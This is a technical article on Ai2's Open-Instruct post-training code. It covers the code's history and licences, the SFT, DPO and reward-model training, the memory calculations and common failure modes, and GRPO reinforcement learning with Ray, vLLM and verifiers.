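# Open-Instruct: the architecture of Ai2's post-training code and its use beside TRL, OpenRLHF and verl

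## What Open-Instruct is, how it grew and what its licences allow

Open-Instruct is the public code that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, uses to turn pretrained language models into assistants and reasoning models. Ai2 used it for Tülu, a series of models built mostly on Meta's Llama, and for much of the post-training of its own OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 models. The repository contains training scripts, data preparation code and the settings behind released models. Most of its oddities arise because it is the code Ai2 uses for its own work.

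### Post-training and the libraries underneath

A pretrained model, or base model, has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions. Post-training is all the later training that shapes how the model answers. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) divides it into three methods: supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

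In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers token by token. The training objective is the same as in pretraining, but the dataset is much smaller and more carefully chosen.

Preference tuning starts from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. Developers can train a reward model on the pairs to score answers, then use reinforcement learning to make the language model favour high-scoring ones. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs without a reward model, to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse one.

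In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes answers and a program checks them, for instance by comparing the result of a maths problem with the known solution. Training rewards the answers that pass, which makes similar answers more likely. Lambert (2026) recalls in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* that the name comes from the Tülu 3 paper. He was that paper's first author and has since founded a separate non-profit, Trillium Labs.

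Open-Instruct does little of the heavy lifting itself. Five libraries carry it:

- Transformers, from Hugging Face, loads models and their tokenizers in a common format. Most openly available models come in that format.
- Accelerate, also from Hugging Face, starts one copy of a training script on each GPU and keeps the copies in step.
- DeepSpeed, from Microsoft, splits a model's weights, gradients and optimizer state across GPUs, so that a model too big for one GPU can still train.
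- Ray starts and coordinates different programs on several machines. Reinforcement learning needs this because some GPUs write answers while others update the weights.
- vLLM generates text quickly by serving many prompts at once and managing GPU memory closely.

### From one paper's code to Olmo 3

Ai2 published the repository on 9 June 2023 as the training and evaluation code for *How Far Can Camels Go?*, a study of open instruction data by Wang, Ivison and colleagues. According to the news list in Ai2's *Welcome to Open Instruct*, the team added support that summer for Llama 2 and then for LoRA and QLoRA, two methods that train a small set of extra weights instead of the whole model. In September it began running evaluations through vLLM, which made them about ten times faster.

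Open-Instruct added DPO on 27 November 2023 with Tülu 2. Ai2 (2023) said the initial script needed at least eight A100 GPUs with 80 GB each to train a 7-billion-parameter model, and had not tried it on more than one machine. QLoRA could fit a 70-billion-parameter Llama on one of these GPUs, but it somewhat reduced quality on long, complex answers.

The next large change came on 1 July 2024, alongside a study of DPO and PPO (proximal policy optimization, an older reinforcement learning algorithm) by Ivison, Wang and colleagues. Ai2 reworked the codebase to support new models and newer package versions, which made the Tülu 2 results harder to reproduce. Earlier versions had fixed the version of Transformers so that others could repeat those results. In the July 2024 text of its *Open Instruct* (2023) page, Ai2 directs anyone who wants to do this to an older commit. The developers call the project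 a research codebase on Ai2's *Installation* page and do not guarantee backward compatibility. A team that wants to repeat a published run should therefore note the exact commit as well as settings such as the learning rate.

The repository took on its present shape, with SFT followed by DPO and then RLVR, with Tülu 3 on 22 November 2024. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) argued that open recipes lagged behind proprietary ones, and that training data and recipes were the most important and least transparent part of post-training. They released their models, data, code and recipes together. Ai2 also published the checkpoint after every stage for the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama versions, so an outsider can start from the SFT model and repeat only the DPO step.

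On 12 February 2025 Ai2 released Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. The model beat its predecessor on almost all of Ai2's evaluations. Olmo 3 followed on 20 November 2025, and the code link in its announcement leads to Open-Instruct.

### The changes of 2026

The main development of 2026 is a move onto OLMo-core, Ai2's separate library for pretraining. The newest Olmo models already use it for SFT. Ai2's *Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct* model card lists OLMo-core for pretraining and SFT, and Open-Instruct for DPO and RLVR. On 26 January, *Add OLMo-core based DPO training module* (finbarrtimbers, 2026) brought an OLMo-core trainer for DPO into Open-Instruct. The first numbered release, v0.1.0, came out the same day and removed the old PPO script, so repeating the PPO half of the 2024 study requires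 an earlier version.

Version 0.2.0 followed on 2 March. According to Ai2's *Releases* page, the new DPO trainer was ready for use and should be much faster than the old one. The release also added the first part of a matching GRPO trainer and a common interface for multi-turn environments, including a sandbox where the model can run code. It fixed two bugs that may have affected results from older versions. One DeepSpeed setting had been discarding gradients, and a second shuffle of the data could pair RLVR prompts with the wrong reference answers, which produced wrong rewards without an error message.

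The move makes the code harder for some outsiders to use. In 2023 Ai2 wrote that most causal language models in Hugging Face format should work with it. Developers have to add each model family to the OLMo-core trainers by hand, and Ai2's *Contributing to Open Instruct* guide, as of spring 2026, gives the additions of Qwen3 and Gemma 3 as examples to follow. This hardly affects people who train Olmo or Qwen3, but anyone with a less common architecture has to write conversion code first or stay with the older scripts for as long as Ai2 keeps them.

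Open-Instruct's main author seems to have changed. In an August 2025 snapshot of Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / allenai / open-instruct issue stats*, Shengyi Huang's account, vwxyzjn, had opened 149 of 358 pull requests, and finbarrtimbers had opened three. In March 2026, finbarrtimbers published Ai2's *v0.2.0* release. In the same snapshot, accounts with no previous tie to the repository had opened 140 of its 160 issues but only 12 of the pull requests.

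Work on Open-Instruct continued after the March release. OpenTrain's *How Far Can Camels Go* page, which matches papers with code, lists the last change as 31 May 2026. Day counts elsewhere on the page show that OpenTrain checked on 1 June, so any later changes would not appear. There is less evidence for the second half of the year. In October Ai2 (2026) reported that its next Olmo was in pretraining and that it had released Olmo-core 3, but did not mention Open-Instruct. On 1 December it published the code for a new research agent in a separate repository, according to its *Introducing DR Tulu 2* announcement. That repository may still build on Open-Instruct, but it is the first place to look for Ai2's newest work on agents.

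Since 19 January 2026, any change to the main code directory has needed an entry in a public changelog or a stated reason for leaving it out (finbarrtimbers, 2025, *Adds a mandatory CHANGELOG.md file that PRs have to update*). This makes it easy for readers to check the current state of the code.

### What is in the repository

As of spring 2026, these are the parts a new user meets:

- `open_instruct/` contains roughly one Python script per method: `finetune.py` for SFT, `dpo_tune_cache.py` and the newer `dpo.py` for DPO, and `grpo_fast.py` for reinforcement learning.
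- `open_instruct/dataset_transformation.py` is shared code that turns datasets into tokens and stores the result for reuse.
- `open_instruct/environments/` holds the tools and environments for reinforcement learning.
- `configs/ds_configs/` holds settings for DeepSpeed.
- `scripts/train/` holds shell scripts that record full commands, such as `tulu3/grpo_fast_8b.sh`, along with small debugging runs.

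The shell scripts are probably the most valuable part for an outsider, since papers rarely print every setting. For the Tülu 3 models, Ai2 also lists what it calls "(almost) the exact command" for each stage. The DPO command for the 8-billion-parameter model uses one machine with eight processes, 16-bit precision and DeepSpeed stage 3, which splits the weights as well as the gradients and optimizer state across the processes.

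In these commands, a number follows each dataset's name. A decimal sets the proportion of the dataset to load, and a whole number sets how many examples to load. So `allenai/tulu-3-sft-mixture 1.0` loads the entire mixture, while `allenai/tulu-3-sft-mixture 1` would load one example. This is easy to get wrong, and Ai2 added a warning about it in v0.2.0.

### Launching a run, inside Ai2 and outside

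Ai2's researchers run their jobs on Beaker, the institute's internal compute platform. They submit them with a script called `mason.py`, which takes a command and runs it on the chosen clusters. A typical submission has `python mason.py` with options for the cluster, priority and budget, then a bare double dash, then an ordinary training command such as `python open_instruct/finetune.py` with its own options. People outside Ai2 can run the part after the double dash directly. The example in the documentation is a good first test because it trains a model of only 14 million parameters on 100 algebra problems and requests no GPU.

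Larger runs need more care, because `mason.py` does several things that disappear with it. It converts the dataset to tokens before the job starts, so that expensive GPUs do not sit idle; outsiders can do the same with the option `--cache_dataset_only`. It points every job at a shared cache of models and data. It also sets a number of environment variables, which Ai2 lists with reasons. One turns off vLLM's cache of compiled code, which is "consistently broken" in Ai2's setup, and another gives some Ray operations five minutes before they time out. A user who copies only the Python command gets none of these. (A fix for a slowdown in NCCL, the library through which GPUs exchange data, sits in the Python source, so everyone gets that one.)

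Reinforcement learning on several machines also needs a Ray cluster before training begins. *Orz Run*, a report on one of Ai2's training runs, includes a simple start-up script for this. The machine with rank 0 starts Ray as the head node, and every other machine joins at its address. The script reads the rank and the address from Beaker's variables, so on another cluster the user has to supply them from the local scheduler. In January 2026, Ai2 added ready-made scripts for SLURM, the scheduler on many university clusters, but only for SFT of Olmo models.

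It makes sense to first try the debugging scripts that need no Beaker account. One runs GRPO on a single GPU with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and another runs DPO on a single GPU with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2. A third uses two GPUs for training and one for generation, which is the smallest version of the setup used in the large runs.

### Scoring the result

The first versions of Open-Instruct included evaluation scripts for ten benchmarks, such as MMLU (exam questions across many subjects) and GSM (school maths). The scripts are still there, but Ai2 no longer maintains them and recommends OLMES, its separate public evaluation code, which it used for Tülu 3. OLMES is the better choice for comparing a new model with Ai2's published results, because scores depend on details of the evaluation as well as on the model. For example, in September 2023 Ai2 switched to the official library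 for one benchmark, with longer reference answers, and announced that the numbers in its own paper would change.

At Ai2, a script named `submit_eval_jobs.py` sends finished models to Beaker for scoring, and the results appear on an internal leaderboard. All of Ai2's example commands for the script turn off the old built-in evaluations. The script is of little use without access to Ai2's clusters. Outsiders can run the same kinds of benchmarks through OLMES, but they have to set up the rest of the process themselves, from picking checkpoints to collecting scores.

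### Licences for code, models and data

Open-Instruct's code is under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use it, change it and build it into a commercial or closed product. Anyone who passes the code on must include the licence text, keep the existing notices and mark changed files. This licence does not cover the models and datasets that Ai2 released alongside the code.

The first Tülu models show why the difference matters. Meta had released the original LLaMA for non-commercial research only, and Ai2 could not hand out altered copies of it. So Ai2 published files that list the difference between each weight in the Tülu model and the same weight in LLaMA. Users who had obtained LLaMA from Meta could add these differences to it with a script in the repository. University researchers could work with the resulting model, and companies could study it but not put it into a product.

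Ai2 licensed Tülu 2 under the low-risk version of ImpACT, a family of licences that it wrote and graded by risk. These licences set conditions on use, so a company that wants to ship a Tülu 2 model should read both the ImpACT licence and Meta's licence for Llama 2, on which the Tülu 2 models are built. The same conditions apply to universities, though they are unlikely to restrict ordinary research.

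Later models follow the licence terms of their base models. The Llama versions of Tülu 3 remain subject to Meta's Llama 3.1 licence, which permits commercial use by all but the very largest companies and sets conditions on naming and acceptable use. Ai2's own models have simpler terms. Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct is licensed under Apache 2.0, though Ai2 adds that it intends the model for research and educational use in line with its Responsible Use Guidelines. Apache 2.0 does not limit commercial use, so the added sentence reads more like a statement of purpose than a prohibition, although a cautious company would want a lawyer to confirm this.

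Datasets are the hardest part to clear. Ai2's training mixtures combine many sources, each with its own terms, and in 2023 Ai2 told users to check them for licences and restrictions. Some contain answers written by other companies' models, and those companies may forbid using them to build a competing model. These restrictions seldom hinder academic experiments, but a company that plans to sell a model trained on one of these mixtures has to check each component and drop those whose terms do not allow this.

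## Training on fixed data: supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reward models

SFT, DPO and reward-model training all use a dataset that is complete before the run starts. The GPUs only read examples and update weights, so these runs don't need Ray or vLLM. They are much easier to operate than reinforcement learning runs, and many of their failures begin in data preparation.

### Preparing the data and running SFT

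For example, the SFT run for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, documented in Ai2's *Tulu3 Reproduction*, starts from the Llama 3.1 8B base model and uses 64 H100 GPUs in eight nodes.

Each training example is a list of messages, and each message has a role (such as user or assistant) and some text. The shared code in `dataset_transformation.py` prepares the examples in this order:

1. It loads the requested amount of each dataset and joins them. A proportion above 1 repeats a dataset, and one of Ai2's newer mixes includes five tool-use datasets at 3.0.
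2. It applies the chat template, which joins the messages into one text with markers where each turn starts and ends.
3. It converts the text to tokens and cuts it off at a maximum length, 4,096 tokens for Tülu 3.
4. It writes a list of labels, with the real token at each answer position and −100 at each prompt position. PyTorch ignores −100 when it computes the loss, so the model reads the prompt but trains only on the answer.
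5. It drops examples with no answer tokens left, for instance because a long prompt filled all the space.
6. It saves the result in a cache for later runs.

The cache matters most on large clusters. Ai2's *Dataset Transformations* gives the example of a 405-billion-parameter model on 32 nodes, where five minutes of tokenizing leaves 256 GPUs idle and wastes about 21 H100 GPU-hours. Without a shared disk, every node may also download the datasets separately.

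Newer mixes take far longer to prepare. According to Ai2's *Verifying SFT tokenization is byte-identical to origin/main*, a full production mix with examples of up to 32,768 tokens takes about eight hours, while a 50,000-example test takes seven or eight minutes. Developers who change the conversion code must show that the new tokens and label masks match the old ones byte for byte. The smaller test would also be useful to outsiders who edit this code.

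Each GPU processes one example at a time and accumulates gradients over two examples before each update, so the effective batch size on 64 GPUs is 128. On a single node with eight GPUs, accumulating over 16 examples gives the same batch size. The learning rate rises to 5 × 10⁻⁶ over the first 3% of the steps and then falls linearly. The run makes two passes over the data and saves a checkpoint after each.

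SFT of an 8B model does not require eight nodes, though they make the run faster. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes using Open-Instruct to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on eight 80 GB A100s, with the same batch size, length limit and learning rate as Tülu 3.

### The two SFT trainers

Ai2 used `finetune.py` for Tülu 3. Open-Instruct now also has `olmo_core_finetune.py`, which runs on OLMo-core. In the May 2026 text of *Supervised finetuning (SFT)*, Ai2 recommends the OLMo-core trainer for most users. It calls `finetune.py` legacy and advises using it only for architectures that OLMo-core does not support yet.

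| | `finetune.py` | `olmo_core_finetune.py` |
|---|---|---|
| Built on | Accelerate and DeepSpeed | OLMo-core |
| Models | Most in Hugging Face format | Families that Ai2 has added, including OLMo and Qwen |
| LoRA | Yes | No option listed |
| Default learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Default passes over the data | 2 | 3 |
| Option for choosing datasets | `--dataset_mixer_list` | `--mixer_list` |

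A Tülu 3 command will not run unchanged on the new trainer, because the option names differ. If the converted command omits the learning rate, the new trainer uses its default, which is 16 times the Tülu 3 value. The old trainer is easier for a first test outside Ai2, because its debugging script runs on one local GPU, while both listed scripts for the new trainer run through Beaker.

On one node, the OLMo-core trainer uses FSDP to split the weights, gradients and optimizer state over all the GPUs. On several nodes it switches to hybrid sharding, in which each node keeps a complete copy of all three, split over its own GPUs. The nodes then only have to exchange gradients, which reduces traffic over the links between nodes, which are slower than those inside a node. Adding nodes therefore speeds up training but doesn't make room for a larger model.

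The Olmo 3 team moved its SFT from Open-Instruct to OLMo-core in 2025 and got eight times the training throughput. Part of the gain probably came from packing, which places several examples in one sequence instead of padding them to equal length. The team was training on reasoning traces of up to 32,768 tokens, where padding can waste a lot of computation, so a user with short examples of similar length should expect a smaller gain. It is unclear whether the old trainer's own packing option was on in the comparison.

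The move narrows the range of supported models. OLMo-core is also still changing. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a replacement for FSDP for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. The paper discusses the design of post-training but does not benchmark it, so it does not update the eightfold figure.

LoRA is another reason to stay with `finetune.py`. The script defaults to a rank of 64, which sets the size of the added matrices, and an alpha (scaling factor) of 16. In 2023 Ai2 got its best results with a larger rank, such as 256, and a learning rate around 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 40 times the rate for full training of Tülu 3 8B. QLoRA did about as well as LoRA in those tests, but the compressed model could not be split across GPUs, so it had to fit on one.

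### The DPO loss

DPO starts from the SFT model and a dataset of pairs. For a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the standard loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. The first logarithm measures how much more likely the chosen answer has become since training began, and the second does the same for the rejected answer. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the loss flattens as the difference grows. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, every token of both answers receives a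 gradient, while prompt and padding tokens receive none.

At the first step the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. This is a useful check on a new run. If training then raises the chosen answer's log-probability by 2 and lowers the rejected answer's by 3, the loss falls to about 0.47 with $\beta$ = 0.1. The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes, so it can fall even when both answers become less likely. The metric `logps/chosen` shows whether this is happening.

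Tülu 3 used `dpo_norm`, a length-normalized version that divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in its answer. *Limite 1B* (2026) explains that in the standard loss, the gap between two answers' log-ratios partly reflects their lengths. A gain of 0.01 per token adds up to 5 over a 500-token answer but only 0.5 over a 50-token one. Dividing by length makes the two gains equal.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide* instead gives the lower raw probability of long answers as the cause, but in DPO the reference model cancels that difference at the start of training. It also warns that length normalization can hurt instruction following, but Ai2 has kept length normalization for Olmo 3.

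Normalizing by length changes the scale of $\beta$. Tülu 3 used $\beta$ = 5, which for a 50-token answer gives each token the same weight as $\beta$ = 0.1 in the standard loss. If someone switches to the standard loss and leaves $\beta$ at 5, the loss will flatten out after very small changes to the model.

DPO can make use of answers that no longer help in SFT. More SFT on answers from Qwen3 32B made the Olmo 3 reasoning model worse. The model improved when Ai2 used the same kind of answers as the chosen responses in DPO pairs, with much weaker answers from Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected ones. The 32B Olmo 3 model rose from 75.8 to 81.9 on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, but fell from 83.9 to 80.6 on IFEval, which tests instruction following. Too much DPO also lowered performance, so Ai2 tuned the number of pairs along with the learning rate.

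### Caching and the memory sum

Because the reference model never changes, Open-Instruct computes its log-probabilities once for every pair in the dataset, saves them and removes the model from GPU memory. Ai2's *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* warns that no training loss appears until this pass finishes, so a run that is working normally can look stuck.

The cache is small. *Reference logprobs cache (DPO)*, which camilablank published for Open-Instruct, holds two 4-byte numbers for each of 259,922 pairs, or about 2 MB. Its filename comes from a hash of the dataset, model, loss type and other settings, so changing any of these makes the trainer build a new cache.

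Mixed-precision training with the Adam optimizer takes about 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for Adam's two running averages. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this comes to 112 GB, too much for one 80 GB GPU. Splitting it evenly over eight GPUs reduces this to 14 GB each.

A reference model in 16-bit precision takes another 14 GB. This adds only 1.75 GB per GPU if the trainer shards it too, but if every GPU holds a full copy, the memory for model state doubles to 28 GB per GPU. Caching avoids this extra memory use and, on a second pass over the data, also avoids running the reference model again.

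Training also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results kept for computing gradients, and this memory grows with answer length. For Llama 3.1, the scores for all 128,256 possible tokens take about 1 GB per 2,048-token sequence in 32-bit precision, and DPO needs two sequences per pair. The usual implementation runs both through the model together. *Tülu 3* describes running them separately, which, together with caching, lowered peak memory on a node of eight H100s.

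The eight A100s that Ai2 recommended in 2023 have 640 GB of memory in total, while the weights, gradients, optimizer state and a sharded reference model need 126 GB. Two GPUs could hold that, but each would have 17 GB left for activations and temporary buffers. Eight GPUs therefore seem a cautious recommendation for short answers but are still a sensible choice for long ones. *WildTrace* (2026) reports running DPO on the 7B Olmo 3 Instruct model with eight GPUs and sequences of up to 16,000 tokens, about eight times Tülu 3's limit.

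Hybrid sharding is limited by the memory of a single node. By the same calculation, a 32B model needs 512 GB, or 64 GB per GPU on an eight-GPU node, and adding nodes does not reduce the amount per GPU.

### Which DPO trainer to use

Ai2's material includes three DPO scripts. The Tülu 3 command for the 8B model uses `dpo_tune.py`, and those for the 70B and 405B models use `dpo_tune_cache.py`. The newest script, `dpo.py`, runs on OLMo-core. Ai2's DPO guide still listed only `dpo_tune_cache.py` in April 2026, but it seems to be behind the code. Ai2 had already changed `dpo.py` to match `dpo_tune_cache.py` by March. `dpo.py` also supports packing and can split individual layers across GPUs.

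`dpo.py` is the script to try first for Olmo, Qwen3 and other models that OLMo-core supports. `dpo_tune_cache.py` is still necessary for other architectures and for LoRA, which causes `dpo.py` to stop with an error. QLoRA with DPO is less proven, because Ai2 supplied a script in 2023 but had not trained any models with it.

### Reward models

Reward-model training uses the same kind of pairs. The script, `reward_modeling.py`, adds a small layer to a language model that turns a prompt and answer into one number, $r(x, y)$. It then minimizes

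$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\left(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\right)$$

The loss falls as the chosen answer's score rises above the rejected one's. The DPO loss has the same form, with the log-ratios in place of the scores.

To train the Tülu 3 reward model, Ai2 started from the 8B SFT model and made one pass over the 8B DPO mixture, using UltraFeedback, a separate preference dataset, for evaluation. Ai2's *Reward Modeling (RM)* describes turning off dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) and starting the new layer with small random weights. The main metrics are accuracy (the share of pairs in which the chosen answer scores higher) and the average margin between the two scores. Evaluation accuracy near 50% means the model has learned nothing useful about which answer is better.

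The 70B Tülu 3 model shares the 8B reward model. According to the documentation, OLMo 2 13B likewise shares the 7B reward model, but Ai2's *OLMo 2 1124 7B RM* model card lists a separate 13B one. Tülu 3 needed a reward model to initialize PPO's value model, but the Tülu 3.1 GRPO command loads none, and Open-Instruct no longer includes PPO. The reward-model script is now mainly useful for repeating older work, ranking answers or running PPO in another library.

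### How these runs fail

A wrong chat template can go unnoticed because the training loss can look normal. Lambert warns in *Lecture 2* that small errors, or a mismatch with the tokenizer, can break training. The model may learn markers that the chat software never sends, and then often fails to stop or writes the user's next turn itself. Open-Instruct's `visualize_token` function prints a prepared example, so users can check in a minute that the turns and the end marker are in the right places.

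Truncation can cause the same failure to stop, because cutting a long answer also removes its end marker. The standard SFT filter keeps such examples as long as some of the answer remains. In DPO, truncation can also remove the difference between the two answers. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) truncates long sequences in its Llama experiment, but for OLMo 2 it keeps only pairs in which both sequences fit within 2,048 tokens. Filtering avoids both problems but removes long answers from the training mix.

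Gradient accumulation can give short answers too much weight. If one step contains an answer of 100 tokens and the next an answer of 1,000, averaging the loss within each step and then across the two makes each token in the short answer count ten times as much as each token in the long one. The correct average is the total loss divided by all 1,100 tokens. *When Data is the Algorithm* weights examples by length for this reason. One sign of the problem is that results change with the batch size per GPU even when the effective batch size stays the same.

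Some copies of the Tülu 3 70B command include `--reduce_loss sum`, which adds the token losses instead of averaging them, but the one in Ai2's documentation does not. Before repeating the run, it helps to check how the installed version of the code combines token losses. In v0.2.0, Ai2 fixed a separate bug that lost gradients during gradient accumulation, but it occurred only with DeepSpeed stage 2, and the Tülu 3 SFT and DPO commands use stage 3.

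The SFT metrics count tokens both with and without padding, so padding waste is easy to measure. If the count with padding is twice the count without it, half of the processed positions are padding, and packing should help a lot.

Small differences in score between models may be due only to the random seed. When Ai2 repeated its Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 runs, the new models scored about the same as the originals. The repeated Tülu 3 DPO model did worse on DROP, a reading benchmark, which Ai2 attributed partly to fragile answer parsing. Scores also vary when the same model is evaluated more than once. In Ai2's Olmo 3 tests, the standard deviation between repeated evaluations averaged about 1.5 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 0.2 on MMLU. A one-point gain on GPQA from a single run is therefore weak evidence that a new data mix is better.

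## Running reinforcement learning with Ray and vLLM

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data, and generating it takes most of the time. *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), Hugging Face's survey of 16 reinforcement learning libraries, calculates the generation time for a step with 64 prompts and eight rollouts per prompt. If every rollout is 32,000 tokens long, one H100 needs about 45 minutes with a 7B model and 3.7 hours with a 32B model. Open-Instruct therefore runs generation and training at the same time on separate GPUs.

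### One training step

The trainer, `grpo_fast.py`, uses Ray to start a group of long-running processes and place them on GPUs. Some of them form the learner, and the others run vLLM inference engines. If an engine crashes in the middle of a rollout, Ray can restart it. One batch passes through these stages:

1. The trainer puts prompts into a queue, and free engines take them.
2. The engines generate several rollouts for each prompt and record the probability of every token they sample.
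3. A verifier gives each finished rollout a score.
4. The trainer compares each score with the others for the same prompt. The difference is the rollout's advantage.
5. The trainer drops groups that would give no gradient and packs the remaining rollouts into longer sequences.
6. The learner computes the loss and updates its weights.
7. The learner sends the new weights to the engines through NCCL.

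While the learner works on one batch, the engines generate later ones without waiting for stage 7.

Tasks with tools or environments add a loop to the second stage. The model writes an action, the environment carries it out, and the result goes into the context before generation continues. Open-Instruct v0.2.0 keeps a shared pool of environments, whose default size is the number of rollouts in progress. An environment can give a reward after every turn, and the trainer adds the verifier's score to the last turn's reward.

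### Verifiers

Olmo 3 used a different check for each kind of task:

| Task | How the verifier scores an answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | Compares the result with a reference answer, using the algebra library SymPy | 0 or 1 |
| Code | Runs a set of test cases | Share of tests passed, or 1 only if all pass |
| Precise instructions | Runs a function for each constraint in the prompt | 1 only if the answer meets all of them |
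| Chat with a reference answer | Asks a language model to compare the two answers | 0 to 1 |
| Open-ended chat | Asks a language model to rate the answer alone | 0 to 1 |

The two chat checks are only loosely "verifiable", since they depend on another model's judgment. The judge was usually Qwen3 32B with its thinking mode off, which anyone outside Ai2 has to host on extra GPUs. Code also needs a separate place to run, because some test suites use hundreds of megabytes of memory for a single program. Ai2 ran the tests on AWS Lambda, a cloud service, where they could not delay the trainer.

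Training on a mixture of tasks protects against overfitting to one verifier. When Ai2 trained a 7B model on precise instructions alone, its score on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, fell as its IFEval score rose. A run on the full mixture reached a similar IFEval score and kept the AlpacaEval score high. Training rewards were lower on the mixture than in the single-domain runs, but benchmark scores were no worse, so a lower reward curve alone is not a reason to stop a run.

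### From PPO to the Olmo 3 trainer

Tülu 3 used PPO, which trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward from each point in an answer. PPO uses the difference between the prediction and the result to determine which tokens to favour. The value model is often as large as the language model, so it can double the memory needed for model state.

GRPO needs no value model, because the other rollouts for the same prompt serve as the baseline. According to Ai2's *Grouped Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, the GRPO version of OLMo 2 7B Instruct beat the original, mostly because a poor starting point for the value model may have hurt the original's PPO run. Ai2 had initialized the value model from a general reward model rather than one trained to predict whether an answer is correct.

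The first GRPO script, `grpo_vllm_thread_ray_gtrl.py`, runs generation and training in separate threads so that they can overlap. Ai2 credits OpenRLHF, another open reinforcement learning library, for the way this script uses Ray and vLLM. The script's successor, `grpo_fast.py`, added sequence packing, a thread that prepares data in the background and a filter that removes groups with no gradient. Ai2 reports that training ran twice as fast on simpler tasks and up to ten times as fast on more complex ones.

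For Tülu 3.1 8B, the new script needed half the GPUs and still ran faster, and the resulting model scored about the same as the original. Ai2's *OLMo 2 32B* announcement describes using GRPO from the Tülu 3.1 recipe, with better training infrastructure, for that larger model too. The division of GPUs changed completely with Olmo 3:

| Run | GPUs for training | GPUs for inference |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3.1 8B, first GRPO script | 12 | 4 |
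| Tülu 3.1 8B, `grpo_fast.py` | 6 | 2 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 16 | 56 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 64 | 160 |

Olmo 3's reasoning models generate answers of more than 10,000 tokens on average, and generation uses most of the hardware. Copying the 6 + 2 split for a reasoning model will probably leave the training GPUs idle for most of the run.

As of spring 2026, `grpo_fast.py` is the script to use. In November 2025 finbarrtimbers (2025) proposed renaming it `grpo.py` and deleting the older GRPO, PPO and online-DPO scripts. The PPO script has been deleted, but the March release notes still use the name `grpo_fast`. The GRPO documentation still gives commands for the older GRPO script, so it is worth checking that the file exists before planning a run with it.

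### The advantage and Olmo 3's objective

In standard GRPO, the advantage of rollout $i$ in a group of $G$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

In a group of five rollouts with rewards [0, 0, 0, 0, 10], the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 4, so the four failures get advantages of −0.5 and the success gets 2. With rewards [0, 0, 0, 0, 1], the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. The advantages are the same, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward.

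Olmo 3 leaves out the division, so the first group's advantages become −2 and 8, and the second group's become −0.2 and 0.8. Reward size now matters: if one verifier gives scores up to 10 and the others give scores up to 1, its tasks get ten times the weight. All of Olmo 3's own verifiers give scores between 0 and 1.

Ai2 removed the division by the standard deviation because it gives more weight to questions that are very hard or very easy for the model. If one of eight rollouts is correct, the standard deviation is 0.33, so dividing by it triples every advantage in the group. If four are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, so dividing by it doubles them.

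The full objective, which training maximizes, is

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} w_k \min\Big(s_k A_k,\ \text{clip}(s_k, 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}, 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\, A_k\Big), \qquad w_k = \min\left(\frac{p_k^{\text{learner}}}{p_k^{\text{vllm}}},\ \rho\right)$$

The sum runs over all $N$ generated tokens in the batch, and $A_k$ is the advantage of the rollout that contains token $k$. The ratio $s_k$ is the token's probability under the current weights $\theta$ divided by its probability under the weights before the update. Both probabilities in $w_k$ are for those earlier weights, but the learner computes one and vLLM computes the other.

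The clip function comes from PPO. Suppose a token belongs to a good answer and $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ is 0.28. Once the update has made the token 28% more likely, raising its probability further doesn't improve the objective, which limits how much a single batch can change the model. Olmo 3 sets the upper limit slightly wider than the lower one, so the probability of good but unlikely tokens can rise more.

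The weight $w_k$ corrects for a mismatch between vLLM and the learner, which can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with identical model weights because they carry out the arithmetic differently. Since vLLM samples the rollouts, the loss weights each token by the learner's probability divided by vLLM's. If the learner's probability is 0.30 and vLLM's is 0.25, the weight is 1.2. If vLLM's were 0.05, the weight would be 6 and that token could dominate the update, so the objective caps the weight at $\rho$. The correction is optional in Open-Instruct, and the flag `--truncated_importance_sampling_ratio_cap` sets the cap.

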